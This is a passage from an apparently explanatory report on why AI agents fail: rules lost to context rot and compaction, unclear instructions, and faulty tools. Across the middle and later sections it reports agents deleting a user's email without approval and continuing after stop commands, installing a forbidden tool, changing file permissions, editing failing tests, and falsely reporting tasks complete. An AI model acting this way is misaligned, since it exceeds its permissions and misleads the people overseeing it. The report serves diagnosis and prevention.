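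Most of the look-alike text in an agent's context is old tool output. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that models did worse when the answer lay in dense tool logs, even when the total length was the same. Some of the most misleading entries used to be correct. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent that itemised expenses in a business program, where each step changed the values on a form. The agent did better when the harness kept only its last five tool calls than when it kept the full history. The study attributes this to outdated form values in the full history.

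*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found, by contrast, that limiting the context made its agents worse, and it attributes their decline to the number of steps. The results may differ because the expense form always shows the current state, so an agent loses little when its history is cut, whereas other tasks need facts that appear only in the old text.

An agent's past successes can mislead it too. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed tools without announcing it and compared agents that had used them before with agents new to the task. The new agents mostly succeeded, but the experienced ones failed most tasks. They copied their earlier call even when the tool's description showed the change, and then wrongly reported success, which could easily be mistaken for lying. This copying resembles self-conditioning, except that the copied call once worked.

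### How an instruction loses its force

A language model decides how much to draw on each earlier token by giving it a score and converting the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose, as a simplification, that a rule is a single token with score s, and that N other tokens each score zero. The rule's weight is then:

weight = e^s / (e^s + N)

With s = 8, the rule gets 75 per cent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 23 per cent among 10,000 and 3 per cent among 100,000. Far fewer tokens are needed to lower the rule's weight if they look like the rule. Adding 100 tokens that score 7 to the first 1,000 cuts it from 75 per cent to under 3 per cent.

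Researchers call this *attention dilution*. A real model has many attention mechanisms in parallel, and training can sharpen their scores, so the formula illustrates the idea but doesn't predict any model's behaviour. *StateGate* (2026) explicitly assumes that dilution makes the probability that an agent acts on an instruction go to zero as the context grows. It also assumes that the agent's failures to follow different rules are independent, so they compound across rules as errors do over many steps. An agent that follows each of eight rules 95 per cent of the time would then follow all eight 66 per cent of the time.

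Attention dilution can't fully explain context rot. In Du and colleagues' experiment, accuracy still fell when the filler was blocked and so took no attention weight from the rest of the text. They suggest that models learn a positional bias during training.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how compliance with rules declines over conversations that stay well within the context window. An agent debugging a web application read eight formatting rules at turn 2 and later had to write a report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of runs at turn 5, but in only 20 per cent at turn 25. It included a required incident number in every run.

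Some of Gamage's results don't fit the paper's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. Mistral almost always obeyed the bans on the first person and the word "however", and Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag. Gamage also acknowledges that the model may keep including the incident number because it sees the number in its own earlier answers. In the same way, one forbidden bullet point can lead the model to write more of them.

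Gamage then separated the effect of the added text's length from the effect of its content. One version of the test added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context, and another added 20 slightly longer descriptions of monitoring tools. The cloud tools raised the share of runs with a broken rule by 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. The monitoring tools produced 38 per cent of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so the text's content mattered more than its length.

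### What compaction discards

A faded instruction is still in the context, but compaction can remove it altogether. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the agent pauses, a model summarizes the work so far, the summary replaces the history, and the agent resumes. Harnesses often do this well before the context window is full, to avoid context rot.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 670 tokens to summarise 10,000 tokens of agent work and about 860 to summarise 100,000. Summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of users' rules across all the methods tested, including two that don't use a language model to write the summary. This share varied widely with the kind of history. With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the rules in research histories and 7 per cent in chats.

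Salle and colleagues found that stronger models also lose rules when summarising. Their programming task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules out of three, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Losses accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule.

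Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which summaries kept 81 per cent of users' instructions. The summaries lost 6 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the prohibitions for that. The model can also recover much of the other lost information by rereading its files, which is why benchmark scores barely fall.

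In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) edited the summaries to show that a missing rule causes violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in a full history of 5,900 tokens. The model broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. Chen takes the full-history result as evidence against a length effect, but 5,900 tokens is too short for this to be strong evidence.

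Chen also had models act on one another's summaries, with 15 runs for each pairing. GLM broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs when it used a summary by DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 broke them in 13 per cent when it used a summary by GLM. The model that wrote the summary may therefore be responsible for a violation that an investigator would blame on the agent.

Losing a rule in compaction explains some violations better than others. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of local policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 points, but raised violations of norms that models already learn in training, such as not leaking personal data, by only 6. In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they began. The cheating may have caused some of the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little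 reason to write it down.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had started deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on her own computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post Willison reproduces on his weblog. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Reports differ on how much email she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion.

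The screenshots look like plain disobedience. Between 6:01 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue told the agent three times to stop. It carried on, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. The loss of the original instruction doesn't explain this, because her messages telling it to stop were new. Perhaps the harness held them back from the model while the agent was working, or perhaps the model received them and continued. Yue was unsure of the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she said she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and might have missed one.

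The exact text the model received before each deletion, with times, would settle the matter. A chat window shows what the user typed, which may be different. If the rule was missing from the summary and the commands to stop arrived late, the agent was not disobeying any instruction in its input. Compaction does not excuse a deletion the agent issued when a command to stop was already in its input.

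Wang and colleagues reconstructed the situation with a gpt-oss-120b agent, 460 emails and the summarising prompt that OpenClaw uses. From 20 saved summaries they ran 100 continuations, each starting with a message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. Only 5 of the 20 summaries had kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations from those summaries and in 28 of the 75 from the rest. These rates are rough because there were so few summaries, but the difference supports Yue's explanation of how the deletions began.

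Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, cutting the odds of a deletion by a factor of 2.9. A missing rule can't explain those 13. In one, the agent wrote something resembling its own approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn. The summaries may be partly responsible. At least one had also changed the task to deleting promotional mail, which restating the rule doesn't correct.

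### Padding the context and restating the rule

An investigator can test for context load by rerunning the task with a short history and with a padded one, stating the rule once in some runs and repeating it near the end in others. Take the agent that must free disk space but keep last week's logs, and suppose it wrongly deletes the logs at these rates:

| History | Rule stated once | Rule restated near the end |
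|---|---|---|
| Short | 4% | 3% |
| Padded with neutral text | 20% | 5% |

Padding multiplies the odds of failure by 6. Restating the rule divides them by 4.8 in the padded history, but only by 1.3 in the short one. This suggests that the long history had weakened the rule's effect and the restatement restored it. Without the short runs, the investigator couldn't distinguish this from the general effect of emphasising a rule. If failures stayed near 20 per cent after the restatement, length might be degrading the agent's work in general, or the padding might have changed something else. If padding made no difference, the investigator should look for another cause.

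Compaction has to be off during these runs. Otherwise the padding may trigger it, and the results will mix failures where the rule was still in context but had less influence with failures where compaction had removed it. To measure the effect of removal, the investigator can add runs that start from a saved summary.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with six rules and an agent that could call tools. The agent behaved as the rule required 28 per cent of the time when nobody had stated the rule, and 73 per cent when the rule stood at the start of a full history of about 100,000 tokens. After compaction the figure was 32 per cent, close to the rate with no rule. It was nearly 100 per cent when the rule was added after the summary. This last condition shortens the history as well as moving the rule, so it doesn't show whether length or position caused the shortfall in the full history.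 Restating the rule at the end of the full history would have separated the two effects.

The test is misleading when the padding changes what the situation seems to be. Pages of unrelated essays in a work log may make the task look like an evaluation. A long record of completed jobs may imply that the user trusts the agent to act without asking. Either impression could change the failure rate regardless of the padding's length, and filler content can affect how often agents take unsanctioned actions. Investigators should therefore try several fillers of the same length, such as spaces, unrelated prose and real logs from similar jobs. If the failure rates differ between them, the padding's content accounts for at least part of the effect.

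Restating the rule just before the agent could break it may also suggest that someone is watching, which could deter an agent that was breaking it on purpose. So even if failures fall after the restatement, an incentive could have caused them, and the investigator still has to rerun the task without the automatic check on free space.

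## Unclear and conflicting instructions

An instruction in the model's context can still fail to specify what the agent should do. It may leave out a necessary fact, use a word with several meanings, contradict another instruction, or describe a situation that has since changed. Human reliability analysts classify these faults as poor procedures, which have some of the largest error-probability multipliers in SPAR-H.

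The table uses the agent that has to free disk space. Its last column lists failures that the studies below found in other tasks.

| Fault | Example | What a competent person would do | How agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Free some space", with no amount given | Look for the answer, then ask someone who knows | Guess, and carry on |
| Vague wording | "Delete old files" | Choose the reading that fits the surroundings and say so; ask if a wrong choice would do lasting harm | Choose a reading silently, or drop the awkward word |
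| Conflict | "Keep last week's logs" and "Get disk use below 80 per cent", when the logs fill the disk | Apply a known order of precedence, or stop and ask | Follow whichever instruction stands out |
| Outdated instruction | "Copy everything to the archive server first", after the server has closed | Stop at that step and report it | Keep trying, or use the old value |

An agent that is missing a fact should ask the user if only the user knows it, since reading more files won't help. If the fact is in the project's records, the agent should look there, because a question wastes the user's time and the user may not know the answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover these two cases.

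### Facts that only a person can supply

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, adapted 300 tasks from existing benchmarks. Half were repairs to real software, and half were questions that the agent had to turn into SQL database queries. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task. Of these 1,131 "blockers", 42 per cent were missing facts, 36 per cent were vague requests and 22 per cent were contradictions. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. The annotators chose facts that an agent could neither guess nor look up, and kept a task only if models almost never passed it without help.

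The agent could ask questions through a tool named ask_human, which used a second language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. This model returned the missing fact if the question was specific enough, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The agent could discover many of the blockers only while working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 per cent of the SQL blockers when it could ask questions but not inspect the database, compared with 61 per cent when it could do both.

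| Model | SQL passed, all facts given | SQL passed, agent must ask | Questions per SQL task | Software passed, all facts given | Software passed, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 69% | 9% |

A task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. The pass rates understate how good agents are at asking questions, because a single unresolved blocker fails the whole task. An agent that finds 61 per cent of blockers would find all four in a typical SQL task on only 14 per cent of attempts, if its chances of finding each were independent. However, the GPT models asked very few questions and found at most 27 per cent of the blockers in either kind of task.

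For Claude Opus 4.6, withholding the facts multiplied the odds of failing an SQL task by about 15. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the annotators picked facts whose absence was decisive. Newer models have improved somewhat. On a later leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had the best result, passing 32 per cent of the software tasks and 29 per cent of tasks overall.

Training can change how often a model asks questions. Trinh and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on SQL tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks.

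### Is "alignment" the right label?

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs into three classes. Tool-use failures were wrong or missing tool calls, and logic failures were bad reasoning. The class called "alignment" covered agents that pursued the wrong objective or made up information. In the SQL tasks, the published percentages work out at 192 alignment failures, against 754 logic failures and 201 tool-use failures. The 192 consist of:

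- 118 in which the agent changed the goal, as when GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges and searched for badges of any kind
- 58 in which it submitted a result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong
- 10 fabrications, such as relying on a database column that the project's notes said did not exist
- 6 in which it deliberately cut the task short or gamed the evaluation, for example by editing a failing test

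All 192 count as alignment failures if the term means that the output departed from what the user wanted, but only the last six do, without more evidence, if it means that the agent had a goal of its own. According to the study, an agent that drops the word "mentorship" doesn't recognise that it has changed the task, which makes this a lapse or a mistake in Reason's terms. An agent also gains little by inventing a column, since querying a column that doesn't exist normally produces an error.

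It is harder to tell why the agent submitted work it had reason to think was wrong. Without the ask_human tool, Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 alignment failures, and in 9 of them it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted anyway. It may have submitted because the work might pass, or it may have had no other way to end the run. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the agent hand back an unfinished task and varying whether it is penalized for doing so. The study didn't vary what the agent stood to gain, so it can't show that incentives caused any of these failures.

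The classification is also less certain than it looks, because the study's agreement score of 0.928 measures how consistently the classifying model gave the same labels on repeat runs. The researchers compared those labels with human judgement by reviewing random samples.

### Facts that are already in the project

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studies requirements that the user doesn't know about. In its running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, so retrying it charges the customer twice. A competent engineer would read the logs and prevent the second charge. Asking the owner wouldn't help, because the owner doesn't know whether the first payment went through.

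The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that the agent can discover from files, records or experiments. The opening instruction covers at most two of them. The agent may submit up to four times, and after each unsuccessful submission a simulated user describes one visible problem, such as a double charge.

Of the twelve models tested, the eight frontier models succeeded on 61 to 83 per cent of tasks at the first submission when every requirement was written down, and on 3 to 28 per cent with the partial instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 64 to 11 per cent, which again multiplies the odds of failure by about 15. After four submissions, the frontier models' range with the partial instruction rose to 23 to 63 per cent. The other four models were small and failed most tasks even with the full instruction, so their results provide little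 evidence about unclear instructions.

Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed runs across all twelve models and gave each a main cause:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Followed a rule of its own instead of the one the project documents | 25 |
| Ran a test that displayed the fault, but changed nothing | 21 |
| Repaired the reported case and left the general fault | 11 |
| Trusted the user's mistaken belief over the records | 10 |
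| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had been working | 4 |
| Behavioural collapse, such as repeating one call or running out of context | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 runs, all involve mishandling evidence about what the task required. Much of the collapse occurred in small models. Of the 18 audited runs by Qwen and Gemma models, 14 ended in collapse, compared with 10 of the other 82.

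Four times in these 21 runs, the agent submitted work after its own test had displayed a fault. The user rejected the work each time, so the agent gained nothing. It may have been trying to hide the fault, or it may have been careless. The audit's evidence fits both explanations equally well.

Incomplete instructions are common outside benchmarks too. The same researchers had annotators read 100 real coding sessions and found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later. For the rest, the agent would have had to ask, or the user would have had to think of them sooner.

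### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often supply the missing facts over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one school maths problem, the user first asked only how long a boy needed to make his snowballs, then gave his speed and his target in later turns. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

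On average, performance was 39 per cent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the text does not explain the drop.

The models mainly became less consistent. A model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which measures what it can do on a good run, fell by 16 per cent. The gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points on average. In the two models tested with the randomness setting at zero, the gap was still around 30 points. A single run of such a conversation is therefore poor evidence of what a model can do or tends to do.

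The models often gave a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that answer when they received the real facts. This resembles self-conditioning. Restating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when it was given the complete instruction.

The effect persists in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team measured a drop of 33 per cent in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. A separate group, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), reran four of the six tasks for *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90 per cent to 48.5 per cent, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 with written reasoning fell from 95 to 61 per cent. Scores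 rose by 20 to 24 points when another model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request.

This group argues that guessing early is a rational habit, because training rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. If so, a past incentive produced the guess, even though the agent gains nothing from it in the current conversation. They also seem to go too far in arguing that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone, because the user's intent is missing from the conversation. By the last turn, the conversation contains every fact, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-message answers largely closes the gap.

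The loss is smaller when each message contains a separate request. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests tool-using agents in ordinary dialogue, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.1 points lower on the second follow-up request than on the first request.

### Conflicting and outdated instructions

A model can detect a conflict between instructions and still follow one of them without requesting clarification. In an example from *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B received a different command for retraining a model from each of five sources. Qwen3.5-27B listed all five commands and then followed the user's latest message.

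*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a more serious case. An agent had a standing instruction to "be resourceful" and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. After forwarded content made the general instruction more prominent, the agent asked for permission to install the tool, then installed it without waiting for a reply. The study attributes this to ambiguous instructions rather than defiance of a clear rule. But most people would let a specific ban override a general encouragement, so ambiguity is at best a partial explanation.

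Old instructions keep some influence after the user replaces them. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had changed the price several times. The model's earlier replies still contained the old figures. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on conversations that included a proposed change to the task. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and by 8.1 points when the user rejected it, even though rejecting it left the task unchanged.

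### Auditing a prompt

A developer can find many of these faults before an agent runs, and an investigator can use the same procedure after a failure:

1. List every instruction the model receives, including those in tool descriptions and saved notes, with the circumstances in which each applies. Mark missing values and vague words.
2. Look for pairs that can apply at the same time and can't both be satisfied. With n instructions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 66 for 12 instructions and 780 for 40, so it helps to group them by the action they govern.
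3. Delete outdated instructions. For each remaining conflict, state which instruction takes precedence and what to do if that doesn't settle the matter.
4. Rerun the situations that trigger each conflict, many times with the old wording and many times with the new. Also rerun some cases that the new wording shouldn't affect.

The disk agent is told to keep last week's logs and to get disk use below 80 per cent. These instructions conflict only when the logs fill the disk, so a test with plenty of other files to delete would never reveal the problem. The fix is to tell the agent to keep the logs even if disk use remains above 80 per cent, and then to stop and report what is taking up the space.

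Adding a correction to the end of a prompt may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt that told an agent to read a reference file before proceeding. In four test cases the agent had no access to files, and the runs timed out. Adding a note further down that told the agent not to use file tools when it had none fixed two of the four. Moving the note above the original instruction and stating that it took precedence fixed the other two. This is a very small sample, and because the note's position and wording changed together, either could have made the difference.

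A rule about which instruction takes precedence can fix one kind of conflict and cause failures in another. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) added a sentence giving a tool's documentation total precedence over the user's saved preferences. Llama-70B's compliance with the documentation rose from 32 to 83 per cent on conflicts about format. But the same sentence led one model to take irreversible actions that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts, which it had usually refused to do before. The sentence didn't mention safety or permissions, and a retest covering only format conflicts would have missed this effect.

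If failures become rarer after an instruction is rewritten, the old wording probably contributed to them. But a clearer instruction may also give the agent a different goal, and this objection matters in the shutdown experiments discussed later.

### The cost of more rules and more questions

Developers can't solve the problem by writing everything down. Each new rule can conflict with any existing rule and adds to the text the model has to process. The user may also not know what to write, as in the payment example. An agent that treats a specification as complete will stop looking for what the specification omits. When Liu, Liu and colleagues told frontier models to treat the owner's words as the full specification, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer of the requirements at the first submission than when told to treat them as evidence.

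Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. In HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, and only 36 per cent of them concerned a real blocker. Extra discussion can also make the work worse. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, a neutral clarification that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

If a question will get the right answer, it is worth asking when:

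chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes the user three minutes to answer. If a wrong guess would waste an hour, the agent should ask whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 5 per cent. If the user could undo the mistake in five minutes, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Before deleting files that have no backup, the agent should ask even if it is almost sure its guess is right.

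## Unreliable tools and wrongly described environments

Clear instructions don't help much if an agent's tools return wrong data or its prompt misdescribes the system it works in. The closest human case is an operator with a faulty gauge, but the operator can walk over to the pump and listen to it. An agent usually knows its surroundings only through its tools, so it has to check one tool against another.

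### Faults by what the agent can see

The table sorts tool faults by what reaches the agent, again using the agent that has to free disk space.

| Fault | Example | What the agent sees | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The command that measures disk use crashes | An error message | Retry once or twice, then use another permitted tool or report the fault |
| Delay | The file server doesn't answer | Nothing, then perhaps a timeout | Find out whether the request took effect before repeating it |
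| Partial result | A list of files stops at the thousandth entry | An ordinary list | Compare its length with a separate count |
| Silent wrong answer | The tool returns yesterday's disk use | An ordinary figure | Check a second source before doing anything irreversible |
| Permission that differs from the prompt | The prompt says the account can only read files, but it can delete them | Nothing, until a command unexpectedly works | Stop and report the difference |

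Agents can repair many of their errors, but only if they notice them. When a tool returns an explicit error, the agent can see that something is wrong. When a tool returns a partial or wrong result without an error, the output looks just like a correct result, so an agent that treats tool output as fact has no reason to retry and bases its next steps on the bad value.

Even a reliable tool will produce some faults over a long run. Suppose a tool fails on 2 per cent of calls, independently each time, and the agent calls it 50 times:

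chance of at least one fault = 1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

So 64 per cent of runs encounter at least one fault, compared with 18 per cent of runs with 10 calls. Real faults often come in clusters, as when a server is down for an hour, and the same number of faults then affects fewer runs.

### Breaking tools on purpose

In fault injection, an experimenter makes a tool fail at a chosen point and records what the agent does next. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for 1,920 trials in all, with at most one fault per trial. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent.

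Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where the tool had worked. They detected the three explicit faults at almost identical rates, although these faults call for different responses. Agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of what a tool returns.

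At these detection rates, and with the earlier example's 2 per cent fault rate and 50 calls, 8 per cent of runs would contain an unnoticed fault if every fault produced an error message, and 34 per cent would if every fault were a silent wrong value.

Explicit faults may have little effect on current agents' performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected technical faults into two benchmarks with a probability of 0.2, and most of their 15 models did nearly as well as they did without the faults. Rewording the instructions lowered performance more. In Kraishan's trials, only a missing tool clearly changed the final state of the environment. Wrong values mostly didn't, but an agent can still pass them on to the user.

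Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Over 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer 46 per cent of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37 per cent of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 17 per cent of the time. The type of fault made a large difference:

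| Fault | Correct | Wrong or unsupported answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

These faults also differ in whether a retry can succeed, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied only the returned content. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 per cent when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. The partial data multiplied the odds of such an answer by about 2.9.

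### Wrong answers that look like lies

Kaynar and colleagues call all these wrong or unsupported answers "fabrication", which suggests that the agent made something up. In one of their examples, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the real figure was $48,750. The agent added up the rows correctly but failed to notice that the others were missing.

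An agent that states a figure after a tool has refused it access is harder to excuse than one that does so after receiving partial data, because it could see that it had no data. Adding an instruction never to invent values distinguished the two cases fairly well. The instruction cut wrong or unsupported answers from 15 to 6 per cent when the tool denied permission, but the rate stayed at about 40 per cent when the tool returned partial data. An agent can't report missing data if it doesn't know that any are missing.

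Checking answers against tool output can miss errors when the tool returns only part of the data. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that made this check partly in code, and the share of wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent overall. When the tool returned partial results, the share fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, because a total computed from truncated rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

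Agents also accept wrong tool output when they could have answered correctly without the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false results from three tools:

| Tool | Final answers that used the false content | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
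| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Stronger models did better on web search, but Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and two others still used the false content about half the time. In the arithmetic tasks, models were much more likely to adopt a wrong number from the code executor than the same number from the user. This suggests that they trust information more when it comes from a tool.

Some agents questioned a tool's result in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. Misplaced deference to the tool is a more likely explanation than lying, because nothing in the task rewarded the false value. A reader of such a transcript could still easily conclude that the agent had lied.

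Results differ on whether telling agents to check tool output helps. In Kraishan's trials, asking two models to check each result had no effect on detection, but Yang and colleagues reduced the use of false content for all three tools by telling agents to verify what they received. The instructions were worded differently, and Kraishan's agents had to notice the bad value in the middle of a longer job.

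The evidence on written reasoning is also mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. But in Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Kraishan relied only on what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

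An investigator can test whether an agent's trust in a tool depends on what the agent stands to gain. Suppose the disk agent has to get disk use below 80 per cent, and the tool wrongly reports 75 when the real figure is 92. The agent stops and reports success, which looks like a false claim made to pass the check. The investigator can then reverse the error, so that the tool reports 92 when the real figure is 75. An agent that simply trusts the tool will keep deleting files unnecessarily. If the agent accepts the favourable reading but double-checks the unfavourable one, its trust depends on what it stands to gain.

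*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same wrong outcome even though only one agent received evidence that contradicted the fault. Only that agent had a chance to correct itself. An investigator should therefore look for the first tool result that exposed the error and check whether it arrived before the agent acted.

### When one agent's output is another's instrument

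When several agents work together, each depends on reports from the others, so a fault in one can spread. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private files worked for different people or organisations. The researchers found that agents sometimes redid one another's calculations, but found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source.

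One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages through the command line. When others accept such a claim, nobody tries again. In another run, an agent preparing a legal document wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", when a second agent had the report and the first had never contacted it. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that without logs of the environment, nobody can distinguish this kind of false statement from deliberate deception. Deception is a real risk in some of their scenarios, such as negotiations, where an agent can gain by misleading the other side.

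One study concludes that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member. This is too optimistic when a fact passes along a chain. If each of five agents passes it on correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, it arrives intact only 77 per cent of the time. The study relied largely on automated labels and doesn't estimate how common each failure is.

False reports of completed work are especially harmful because another agent may act on them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts and control of their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. One agent had to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email program without properly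 checking whether the secret was gone. The missing tool helps explain why the agent used such a crude workaround, but not why it didn't check the result properly.

### A broken tool and a broken rule

A faulty tool can also lead an agent to break a rule. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate worrying behaviour by AI models, summarises an experiment by Singh in which the prompt told Gemini 3 Pro to use only one specified tool. When Singh corrupted that tool, the model used something else, which could look like deliberate deception. It stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool didn't work.

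The post treats this as a benign failure, and the result shows that the gap in the instructions mattered. But "use only this tool" forbids the alternatives whether or not the tool works. The model may have read the rule as applying only while the tool worked, or it may have understood the rule and prioritised finishing the task. New instructions could stop the behaviour in either case, because they clarify the rule and give the model an acceptable way to end the task. A rerun could distinguish these explanations by leaving the rule unclear but letting the model return unfinished work without a penalty. If it still used the forbidden tool, the misreading would be the more likely explanation.

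An agent is sometimes right to work around a fault. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents that lacked permission to read a file could change the permission themselves. When the experimenters allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 10 to 82 per cent, and they counted those runs as correct recoveries. If someone at a company had restricted the file on purpose, the same action would be a security breach. Developers should therefore state which repairs an agent may make and what it should do when none of them works.

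### Models that reached real organisations

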